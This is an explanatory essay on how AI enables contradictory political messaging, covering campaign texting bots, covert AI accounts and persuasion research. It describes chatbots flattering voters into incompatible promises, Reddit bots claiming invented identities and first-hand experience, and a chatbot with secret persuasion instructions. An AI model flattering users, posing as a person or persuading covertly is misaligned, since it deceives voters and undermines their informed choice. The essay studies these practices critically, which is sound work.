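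The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told Javaid (2026), for *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that in political texting a person nearly always writes the first message and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos advises campaigns to keep the opening to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, told Javaid that the bot answers within 30 seconds in any language. He told Deseret News that recipients can message the number again at any time until the campaign ends.

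The largest deployment with published numbers took place in the spring of 2026, before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters the group had identified as undecided. One message read in part, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time". The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Deseret News reported more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

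That means about 0.9% of the people texted responded. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a competitor, told Javaid that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Perhaps he counts a reply of "stop" as a response but not as a conversation, or perhaps many people got several texts each. Either way, a campaign that texts a million people can expect roughly ten thousand conversations, far more than a reporter could collect by asking around.

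The main limit on what a bot may say is the material the client supplies. In Wisconsin that was Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and the election details that voters asked about. Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos differs from ChatGPT and similar products, which use large language models to create new content, because it relies solely on data from Defend Our Courts. But a system that answers any question in any language within seconds almost certainly composes its replies with a language model. Presumably he means that the model may take its facts only from the client's documents.

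A rule like that protects voters against some inventions, such as an endorsement that a candidate never received. It does much less to prevent selective messaging, because the client chooses the documents and the bot chooses which of them to use for each voter. A bot confined to accurate documents about Harris could have supplied much of either Future Coalition script. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Wisconsin bot did this. Its recipients all belonged to one segment, undecided voters, and it told them what it was.

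The conversations also give the campaign information about voters. Carroll told Deseret News that Convos can report which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. *Using AI-Powered Text Messaging Platform to Scale Interactive Voter Engagement* (2026), an interview on the podcast Digital Politics with Karen Jagoda, presents the product partly as a way to gauge opinion in a targeted group. Javaid reports that the bots gather data on what each voter wants and that campaigns use it to shape later messages. After the election, in *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid wrote that the data AI companies had accumulated would help serve future ads to "hyper-specific audiences".

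The information voters give campaign bots may matter more to contradictory messaging than anything the bots have said. Future Coalition had to guess people's views on Gaza from their ZIP codes, and must have guessed wrong about many households. A voter who texts a bot about her rent or her son's deportation hearing tells the campaign which segment she belongs to and what she would like to hear.

It is hard to say how many campaigns use these services. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had about half that number. Santalucia said clients prefer to keep quiet about it, partly to protect their methods and partly because nobody knows how the public will react. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a House seat in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to block new data centres that lacked local support. But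 he told CBS News, for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), that his team had decided to text voters with AI chatbots as another way of making people feel listened to.

### Contradiction by design and by accident

A campaign could easily make a bot contradict itself on purpose by adding a line to its instructions that tells it to promise farmers that a subsidy will stay and everybody else that it will go. That line would be proof that the contradiction was deliberate, as it was when Future Coalition used two scripts.

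Generative AI can also produce contradictory messages by accident. Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) cites experiments in which leading models affirmed users' actions substantially more often than human respondents did. A campaign bot with this tendency could commit a candidate to positions that nobody on her staff chose.

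Suppose a candidate's platform promises "clean air and good jobs" in a town with an oil refinery. A woman who lives beside the refinery texts the campaign's chatbot to ask whether the candidate will be tough on it, and the bot says yes, based on the promise of clean air. A man who works there asks whether his job is safe, and the bot says yes, based on the promise of good jobs. Each answer is a fair reading of the platform, so a supervisor who checked either one alone would approve it. But the woman now expects strict enforcement, while the man expects the refinery to be left alone.

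Each voter interprets a vague leaflet privately. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear gives each voter an interpretation in writing. That makes a conflict between two voters' interpretations worse for the candidate, but also detectable by anyone who can obtain both conversations.

There is no public example of a campaign bot doing this. The nearest evidence is a warning and an anecdote. Nathan Rifkin, whose firm Scale to Win runs texting for progressive groups, told Javaid that chatbots can give false information and that people can lead them into saying "some pretty horrific things", which is worse when the bot speaks as the candidate. He gave no example, and he sells a competing service. Matt Lusty, a consultant, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican", and it recommended a candidate because, it falsely said, Donald Trump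 had endorsed him. ChatGPT was not working for any campaign, and one wrong answer doesn't establish a tendency, but the error did match what such a voter would want to hear.

Human volunteers also improvise, and campaigns have never known exactly what their canvassers said on doorsteps. But volunteers' mistakes vary from person to person, while a bot with a particular leaning repeats it in every conversation where the subject comes up. The bot also produces a written record, so whoever runs the service could search all of the conversations for conflicting promises. Voters and reporters can't, because each voter has only their own conversations.

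Even an outsider who obtained the texts would have trouble telling whether the contradictions were deliberate. If the bot's position shifts only with what voters say during the conversation, an agreeable model is enough to explain it. If it shifts with something the campaign knew beforehand and the voter never mentioned, such as party registration, somebody probably gave the bot that information for a purpose. But the campaign may be responsible even in the first case. It could have instructed the bot to agree with everybody, or noticed the accidental leaning in its weekly summary of conversations and left it alone because it seemed to be winning votes.

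It may also be unclear who made a promise. In Wisconsin the bot belonged to an outside group, and a spokesperson for Taylor said her campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups". If the bot had given two voters incompatible assurances about her, she could truthfully have said she made neither.

### Covert accounts

Covert accounts pose as ordinary people with no campaign behind them, whereas a campaign's text message normally makes clear which candidate it favours. Their operators are known to have used AI to write for both sides of an argument. In August 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian influence operation known as Storm-2035. The operation had used ChatGPT to write articles and short comments on subjects including the US presidential election. Some of the X accounts that posted the comments posed as progressives and others as conservatives.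 Most of the posts got few or no likes, shares or replies.

Each invented person in such an operation can hold consistent views while the operator promotes contradictory ones, much as some donors fund one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. A reader on X would have seen a progressive and a conservative disagreeing, which is common there. OpenAI was better placed to notice the contradiction because the same customers had asked its software for both voices.

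Propagandists of this kind may not care who wins. They could be arguing both sides simply to make Americans angrier with one another. In the Future Coalition case, by contrast, both messages were meant to help defeat Harris.

The most detailed record of covert AI accounts comes from an academic experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI-written accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. They didn't tell the users, and told the moderators only on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had finished. The moderators made it public on 26 April. In the outcry that followed, the researchers' draft paper disappeared from public view and Reddit banned the accounts. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

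The moderators later released the 1,532 comments, which 33 accounts had posted in 1,515 threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed them. The experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 to test three kinds of reply: generic replies, replies tailored to the person, and replies from a model trained on comments that had previously changed minds on the forum. For the tailored replies, other language models first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The system then produced 16 candidate replies to each post, had a language model compare them, and posted the winner after a random delay. According to the public disclosures, the researchers who ran the experiment had instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

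Jaidka and Ahmed found that in 42.9% of the comments the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic experience. In 64.7% it appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. People who write counter-arguments on the same forum mostly make no claim to authority. A language model coded the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors in the 100 identity decisions they checked. They also found references to other people's identities in 46.1% of comments, but this measure looks loose, since one of their examples is the word "Teenagers".

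The software tailored the speaker as well as the message. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the issue has become "who appears to be speaking" as well as who receives which message. A voter who distrusts campaigns may well listen to a stranger who says he has been through the same thing. If that stranger says he is 25 one day and 60 the next, he is contradicting himself, but claims to be a nurse in one thread and a veteran in another could both be true.

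The accounts' opinions must have varied as well, because the forum requires a reply to challenge the view in the post above it. If one user attacked a policy and another defended it, the system would have argued for the policy in one thread and against it in the other. It was not promoting a particular cause, and one of the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed print defends the chicken at Costco, an American supermarket chain. The researchers did not design the accounts to contradict themselves. They designed them to change minds one person at a time, which did not require an account to be consistent with what it had told somebody else.

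Jaidka and Ahmed coded each comment separately and did not compare an account's identities across threads, so it is not yet known whether individual accounts told incompatible life stories. The 33 accounts probably did, because they made 657 comments with a claimed identity, or about 20 each, and 20 identities that software picked to suit 20 different arguments are unlikely to fit one person. The dataset is public and covers all 33 accounts, so somebody could sort the 657 comments by account and count the accounts with incompatible stories in a few days.

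## What does a sender gain by it?

A sender gains from contradictory messages if each audience responds better to its own version than to a shared one, and loses if somebody compares the versions. Economists worked out much of this logic before online advertising existed. Experiments on persuasion, many with chatbots, now give some idea of how many minds a sender can change, though most test something milder than contradiction.

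### Private and public promises

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when a listener should believe what economists call cheap talk, meaning claims that are free to make and that nobody can check. In their model, a speaker knows which of two things is true, and each of two listeners would act differently depending on which. The speaker cares what the listeners do. The listeners understand the speaker's motives, so they believe a claim only if the speaker would have no reason to make it falsely.

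Suppose a candidate knows whether she will raise taxes to pay for public services, and her two audiences don't. Each audience has a number for how much better off she is if that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. She wants to be honest with an audience if its number is positive and to mislead it if the number is negative. In private, an audience can believe her only if its number is positive whichever plan she has. In public, both audiences hear the same statement, so her incentive is the sum of the two numbers, and they can believe her only if that sum is not negative under either plan. The figures in this table are invented, and each sum lists the audiences in the order the row names them.

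| Audiences | If she plans a tax rise | If she plans none | Who believes her in private | Who believes her in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists and undecided voters, small temptation to mislead the voters | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Activists | Both |
| Activists and undecided voters, large temptation | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Activists | Neither |
| Unions and employers | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 | Neither | Both |

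The activists need to know her real plan to campaign for it, and she wants them to know. Undecided voters dislike tax rises, so she would always like them to think that none is coming, and they have no reason to believe what she tells them in private. If misleading them is worth only a little to her, she will be honest when she speaks to both groups at once, because deceiving the activists would hurt her more. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. If misleading the voters is worth a great deal, she will mislead both groups when she speaks to them together, and the activists lose the honest answer they would have got in private. This is subversion, and it is a reason to keep some conversations private. For example, people who write letters of recommendation may be less frank if they expect the subject to read them.

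Suppose a politician is considering a tax rise that unions want and employers don't. In private, she would promise each group what it wants whatever she planned, so neither has a reason to listen. When she addresses them together, a false promise that pleases one group would displease the other, so she may as well tell the truth. This is called mutual discipline, and Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a politician with liberal and conservative constituents could be in this position.

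That depends on her caring about more than votes. In the table, the unions' trust is worth more to her when she plans to raise taxes, perhaps because they will help her pass the bill. If she only wants to win, and the unions have three votes for every one the employers have, she will announce a tax rise in public whatever she plans. Speaking in public then stops her from promising the two groups opposite things, but her promise may still be false.

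If listeners are as shrewd as the model requires, a sender gains nothing from contradictory private promises, because everyone ignores them. So a sender who does gain from contradiction must be exploiting something the audience doesn't know. Future Coalition's Michigan ads, for example, depended on viewers not knowing who was behind the praise.

Experimental evidence also suggests that listeners are less shrewd than the theory requires. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play the game for money. A sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a true or false message to one or two receivers, who then chose an action. In ten comparisons between a two-receiver game and the one-receiver games that made it up, senders' honesty changed as predicted every time, while receivers adjusted their trust correctly in eight. Receivers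 judged the sender mostly by their own relationship with the sender and partly ignored the other receiver. In the one-receiver games, they also tended to trust senders more than they should have.

The students' mistakes got smaller with practice. Voters get far less practice and no table of the candidate's payoffs, so they probably trust private messages more than the students did.

### Deceiving just over half

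Private messages can help a sender even when voters know her strategy. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) models a politician who needs only half the votes plus one. Suppose voters will support her if they think her plan is more likely to be good than bad, and they initially think there is a 40% chance that it is good. If the plan is good, she tells everyone so. If it is bad, she tells just over half of the voters, chosen at random, that it is good, and tells the rest the truth.

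Suppose 40 of 100 such politicians have good plans and 60 have bad ones. A voter hears "good" from all 40 with good plans and from about 30 of the others. When he hears it, the claim has a 40 in 70 chance of being true, or 57%, which is enough to win his vote. All 100 politicians win this way, but if they had to make their claims in public, all 100 would say that the plan was good, the voter would learn nothing, and they would all lose. With a large electorate, the strategy works as long as voters initially give the plan more than a one in three chance of being good.

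The voters in this example all want the same thing, and the politician divides them at random. She gains only because they don't compare messages. A politician with a good plan never tells voters that it is bad, so a single voter who received that message could expose her by sharing it with the others.

*Going Public* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about private messages. It models a group that votes on a principal's proposal, and proves that the principal does at least as well by addressing everybody publicly. He gains nothing from being able to tell members different things, and may gain from the credibility of a public statement. Both results are theorems, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions. Salcedo's model also assumes that voters know the exact odds that a politician is lying to them, which real voters don't. His result shows that a politician can gain by contradicting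 himself even when voters aren't naive, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

### The price of exposure

Suppose sending two incompatible versions wins a campaign 2,000 more votes than a single version would, and exposure would lose it 10,000. If the chance of exposure is p, the campaign's expected gain is 2,000 − 10,000p votes, which is positive only when p is below 20%. In general, the break-even chance is the votes gained divided by the votes lost if exposed.

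This is why detection can deter campaigns even if it misses most cases. If checkers caught only one in four contradictory campaigns, this sender would still expect to lose more than it gained. The campaign has to know the odds, however, because it acts on its own estimate of the risk. The exposure also has to come before people vote.

The gain should be net of the cost of making the second version. If writing, filming and testing it used up money that could otherwise have won 1,500 votes, the net gain is only 500 votes, and contradiction is worthwhile only while the chance of exposure is below 5%. If AI makes the second version almost free, that threshold rises to 20%, even if the message is no more persuasive.

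If voters and the press treat one contradiction as badly as 50, a campaign that has already risked one may have little reason to stop there. Suppose that each contradictory segment gains the campaign 200 votes and adds a separate 3% chance of exposure, and that any scandal loses it 10,000 votes. Ten segments bring in 2,000 votes with a 26% chance of a scandal, for an average loss of about 2,600, so the campaign would do better to avoid contradictions. Fifty segments bring in 10,000 votes with a 78% chance of a scandal, for an average loss of about 7,800, which leaves the campaign about 2,200 votes ahead. A scandal over 50 versions would probably lose more votes than one over ten, which weakens the argument.

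A sender with no reputation may lose almost nothing by being exposed. If contradictory messages gained it 2,000 votes and exposure lost it 1,000, it would come out ahead even if exposure were certain. Future Coalition kept running its conflicting ads after reporters had set them side by side, as one would expect of a disposable super PAC. Deterring such a group requires making exposure harm someone else, such as a donor with a reputation to lose.

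A campaign that fears exposure can also be vague instead of consistent. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants both to stay. If he says who will get the job, the other will leave, but if he says nothing, both may stay in hope. A vague candidate gets some of the same benefit and leaves no second version for anyone to find. Better detection could push some senders toward vagueness.

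How much exposure hurts a sender depends on how voters react to a contradiction. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a related experiment on warnings. It involved 2,144 Americans, each of whom held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued against the belief over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

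Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion. People who read the warning wrote more and argued back more.

If exposure only made people this much harder to persuade, the campaign in the example would lose 560 of its 2,000 extra votes and keep the other 1,440. To deter senders, exposure has to turn people against them. The experiment warned people about bias, though, and they may well react more strongly to proof that a campaign had told their neighbours the opposite.

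### Matching the message to the reader

The 2,000 votes in the example were also invented. The obvious source for a better figure is research on whether tailored messages persuade more than generic ones. Ben Tappin and colleagues produced an influential early result in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing ads to suit one attribute of the audience, such as party, could be 70% more effective at moving support for a policy than showing everyone the single ad expected to work best overall. The advantage depended on the policy. On an immigration policy, only the tailored ads clearly moved opinion, while on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everybody, even randomly chosen ads did.

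An improvement of 70% is small in absolute terms, because single messages don't move people far. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that AI-written messages typically shifted support by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as messages by ordinary people. If a generic message moves someone 3 points, one that is 70% better moves them about 5.

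Language models can tailor a message to one person at a time, and in 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested whether this makes messages more persuasive. Their web application fed each participant's details to GPT-4, which wrote that person a message on the spot (University of Oxford, 2024). According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, more than 8,000 people took part, the issues were renewable energy, NATO, digital privacy and sanctions on China, and GPT-4 worked from ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. Some participants instead got messages tailored to attributes they didn't have, which let the researchers separate the benefit of a good fit from the benefit of a more specific message. GPT-4's messages were persuasive in general, but on average the correctly tailored ones did no better than generic ones.

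*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported that ads matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than ads that were not. According to Tech Policy Press, participants rated how persuasive the ads seemed and took a test of openness to experience, a standard personality trait. In a further study, a language model rewrote real ads for people high or low in openness, and a language model also judged the results. People can call an ad persuasive without changing their minds, so these ratings are weaker evidence than a measured change in attitude.

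Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape* prints one of the rewritten ads. The original called for vaccines to be available to everyone, everywhere. The version for open people invited them to "experience the extraordinary" and join a global movement, while the one for less open people told them to protect their families and "take the traditional approach". The version for less open people shifts from universal access to getting one's own vaccine, but both versions favour vaccination and anyone could agree with both.

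Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later compared personalisation with other ways of making AI persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Personalisation added less than one percentage point on average.

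Information helps a sender most. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. Its advantage came mainly from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A sender with a tool like this has less reason to tailor their messages, since a well-informed argument works on many kinds of people.

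Other studies have found similar results, with exceptions. In experiments described by PsyPost (2026), Lisa Argyle and colleagues found that AI-written arguments moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and customising them added little to a good generic argument. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that people liked AI-written product ads for their personality type about as much as human-written ones, but preferred the AI's ads 59% of the time when both used general appeals such as authority or scarcity. The paper also cites a contrary result from earlier research on live debates, in which GPT-4 with demographic facts about its opponent was more persuasive than a human in roughly two thirds of trials. Tailoring may matter more in a back-and-forth argument than in a single message.

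The widest geographic test is *AI meets politics* (2026), a study in 15 countries of AI-written messages tailored to people's political orientation, age or personality.

Tailoring can also backfire if the message reaches the wrong person. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read appeals from six cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. Some appeals suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a very different person. The mismatched appeals did worse in one experiment, with 658 people, and the well-matched appeals did better in the other, with 642. The stakes were tiny, but the penalty for a mismatch matters to a sender of contradictory messages, who can't fully control which audience sees each one.

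### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a political message or discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, like commercial assistants, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

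One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue for UBI with its opponents and against it with its supporters, whenever the subject could come up naturally and at most once a session. A control group used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then, as part of the final survey, had one conversation with a bot that openly tried to change their minds about UBI. The study paid all three groups to hold at least ten conversations a week, on any subjects they liked.

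The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. If a question about a UBI of $1,500 a month had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

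The main obstacle was that too few people encountered the argument. The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden group to meet an argument about UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the final share to 60%. They had picked UBI because it fits many everyday subjects, but it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Across the platform, economic problems accounted for 1.8% of conversations, immigration for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%.

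Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between hidden and open conversations. The instructions raised the share of people who encountered at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about twice the average, or 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably too weak to have much effect. Sentences that named UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

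The hidden group also became slightly suspicious, rating the chatbot as more biased and more inclined to persuade. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The difference was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation on each measure. A bolder instruction would have produced more arguments and more suspicion. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained its model to persuade could perhaps do better. The participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them warier.

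These results fit what people have seen outside the laboratory. A week before they appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign can buy superhuman persuasion, there should be signs of it working, and that there is no evidence of any. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects it to be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence. The lack of visible effects is weak evidence on its own, since nobody could tell from an election result that a campaign had won 2,000 votes this way. The experiment is stronger evidence because it measured the effect directly.

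CBS News reports that campaigns sometimes use texting bots to persuade voters. These bots avoid part of the problem by starting the conversation, but people still have to reply. At the Wisconsin response rate, a million texts would lead to about 10,000 conversations. If each were as effective as the open conversation about UBI, around 2,100 people would change sides, close to the gain in the worked example. That estimate is generous because few Americans have firm views on UBI, voters hold on to a preferred candidate more firmly than to an opinion about an unfamiliar policy, and the researchers measured the change straight after the conversation.

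### Taking opposite sides

In the tailoring experiments, the sender wanted the same thing from everyone, such as support for renewable energy, and varied only the argument or wording. A sender that contradicts itself varies the claim or promise itself, and the gain can be quite different.

Suppose 500 people in a district will vote for whichever candidate supports a new airport runway, and another 500 will vote for whichever candidate opposes it. A candidate who takes one position gets 500 votes. If she promises the runway to its supporters and tells its opponents she will stop it, she gets 1,000. The extra 500 votes don't depend on matching her wording to anyone's personality, so even a clumsy leaflet would work if people believed it.

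The small effects of personalisation therefore put no upper limit on what a sender can gain from contradiction. Even if tailoring the wording is hardly worth the trouble, making two incompatible promises might be. The large effects of AI conversations are not evidence that contradiction works either, because the bots were arguing for a position and had no need to contradict themselves. None of these experiments measured how many extra votes a candidate gets by taking each voter's side.

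The bot that Velez and colleagues built argued against UBI to its supporters and for it to its opponents, whereas a flattering politician would agree with both. If the bot had worked better, the two groups would have moved towards each other, which wouldn't help anyone trying to win a vote on UBI. Velez and colleagues built it to measure persuasion, and we can learn little from their result about what a sender gains by telling people they are right.

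*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among people who had not. The models and instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

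A sender who takes each audience's side is always talking to people who already agree, so if the petition result carries over to elections, the main benefit would be getting them to act. The runway's supporters and opponents could both turn out, volunteer or donate for the same candidate, each believing she was on their side. This inference is tentative because the difference between attitudes and action came from an exploratory analysis, the participants were taking a paid survey, and signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

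The runway example also suggests that a campaign gains most by contradicting itself on issues that will decide some people's votes and on which those people don't already know the candidate's position. National issues that the press covers closely, such as abortion, rarely meet the second condition. Local and specialised issues often do, and because fewer reporters cover them, the contradiction is also less likely to be exposed.

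## What do public ad archives record, and what do they miss?

Showing that a sender has contradicted itself requires both messages, and for online ads the natural place to look is the platforms' own archives. Meta shows the public roughly who saw a political ad but not whom the sponsor targeted, while Google does nearly the opposite. Both companies rely heavily on advertisers to declare which ads are political. Google has also withdrawn its records of past political ads in Europe.

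### The Meta Ad Library

The Meta Ad Library is a website where anyone can look up the ads now running on Facebook and Instagram. Meta keeps ads about social issues, elections or politics for seven years. Other ads disappear when they stop running (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*), except that ads delivered in the EU or the UK now stay for a year, according to Zernio, a software company whose product searches the library. Programs can also request data in bulk through an interface called an API, which allows searches by keyword or for up to ten Facebook pages at a time.

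Meta's *Table schema*, a guide for researchers, lists what each political ad record contains: the ad's text, headline and link captions, the page that ran it, its languages, and its start and stop dates. Each record also includes the sponsor's name, as the buyer supplied it, and a link to a copy of the ad.

Archives report spending and impressions only as ranges, such as $100 to $499, or 10,000 to 50,000 impressions. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (Brady and Islam, 2025) uses the midpoint of each range for 8,047 American ads collected from October 2024. Midpoints are a sensible shortcut, but they can be far off for campaigns made up of many small ads, which AI makes cheap to produce. Two hundred versions costing $100 to $499 each could total anywhere from $20,000 to nearly $100,000. Small ads usually outnumber large ones, so the true total is probably nearer the lower figure.

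Meta reports what percentage of the people reached were in each age band and gender, and in each region (in the United States, each state). These figures show who saw an ad, not whom the advertiser targeted. Since May 2022 Meta's public site has also given targeting totals for each advertiser, so a reader can find out which interests a page targeted, but not which of its ads targeted them.

The text field holds what the sponsor typed to go with a video, but not the narration. A keyword search for "Palestine" would miss an ad that used the word only in its narration, as a Future Coalition script did. To check the narration, a researcher has to open each video through its own link, because Meta doesn't offer batch downloads.

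### The Ad Targeting Dataset

Meta keeps sponsors' targeting choices in a separate collection, the Ad Targeting Dataset, which covers political ads since 3 August 2020. For each ad, it records the ages, gender, languages and places (down to ZIP code) that the sponsor selected, and any interests, job titles, schools or behaviours that the sponsor included or excluded. The ID numbers match those in the Ad Library, so a researcher can join the two tables to see each ad's text and the places its sponsor targeted, both of which are needed to search for contradictory ads.

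According to Meta's *Overview* of the dataset, only approved users can query it, and only inside Meta's online environment. Applicants had to belong to an academic or research institution, which ruled out most reporters. Meta has accepted no applications since 19 December 2025, according to its *Get access* page.

Even approved users get the data late. On the first of each month, Meta adds ads up to the 21st of the previous month. An ad that started on 22 October therefore appears on 1 December, about a month after an American general election. As a result, approved users can't match ad texts to ZIP codes for the last days of the campaign until after the election.

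The dataset is weakest on custom audiences, which are lists of people, such as donors or registered voters, that an advertiser uploads for Meta to match with its users. It shows whether an ad used such a list but not who was on it. For ads from before November 2021, it may wrongly show that an ad used no list, because Meta didn't keep track of lists that advertisers later deleted.

When an advertiser edits an ad's text or targeting, Meta stores the result as a new ad with a new ID, so a sponsor can't replace one promise with another under the same ID. Ten entries with identical text may also be a single ad whose sponsor changed the audience nine times. The number of ads is therefore a poor measure of how many different messages a campaign sent.

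### Google and the other platforms

Google's Ads Transparency Center keeps political ads for up to seven years and other ads for 365 days, according to the trade publication PPC Land. For political ads, it publishes spending and impressions. In the United States, it also shows the places, ages and genders the sponsor selected, which is how reporters learned that Future Coalition's Michigan ads were going to Dearborn. Google lets political advertisers target by few other criteria, so the published settings cover nearly all of the targeting.

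Google's ad archive makes it hard to find YouTube ads by what they say. NetLab UFRJ's *YouTube*, a chapter of an April 2026 index of platform transparency, describes the Brazilian laboratory's tests in the EU, the UK and Brazil. Users could filter ads by advertiser, date, region and format, but could not search for words. In the UK, researchers can download records of political ads in bulk, but each record links to the ad instead of including its content. Google also doesn't disclose a breakdown of who saw an ad or whether the sponsor made it with AI. A reporter who already suspects a particular PAC can quickly find its ads, but one who wants every ad that mentions a fracking ban would have to open them one at a time.

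Snapchat is small but unusually open, and publishes the ZIP codes that political advertisers choose. TikTok bans political ads, so it has no political archive, and any that get past the ban are hard to find. X, then called Twitter, banned political ads in 2019 and allowed them again in 2023. Neither TikTok nor X offered an ad archive in Brazil as of 2024.

### Whom the sponsor chose and who saw the ad

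An ad's budget rarely covers everybody in the targeted audience, so the platform chooses which of them see it. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* that Facebook makes this choice to serve both the advertiser's goal, such as clicks, and its own, such as keeping people on the site.

Outsiders can rarely measure how far delivery departs from targeting, because they need targeting and delivery data for the same ads. Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, had both for 81,549 ads that ran during the 2021 German federal election and cost €9.8 million in total. They compared the ages and genders each party targeted with those of the people Meta showed its ads to, giving more weight to ads that cost more.

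Every party reached a younger audience than it had targeted, except the far-right AfD, which reached an older one. The difference between the targeted and actual age distributions ranged from 4.6 years for the Social Democrats to 6.4 for the Greens. The AfD reached about 13% more men than it had targeted, while the Greens reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men. Nobody outside Meta can make this comparison for other criteria, because Meta doesn't reveal how many of the people who saw an ad met those criteria. This is a serious omission, since 72.3% of the ads used something beyond age, gender and place, such as interests, employers or uploaded lists.

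Spending was also a poor guide to exposure. On average, a euro bought the Greens 36 impressions and the AfD 203. If a sponsor spent the same amount on two versions of a message, one could have reached several times as many people as the other.

A sponsor's ads can also reach different audiences without the sponsor requesting it. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110,000 ads from 453 parties and 968 candidates in the three months before the 2024 European election, focusing on ads open to both men and women. For each ad, they subtracted the share of viewers who were women from the share who were men. The difference was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for other parties, after the researchers adjusted for content, timing, platform, country and the ages targeted.

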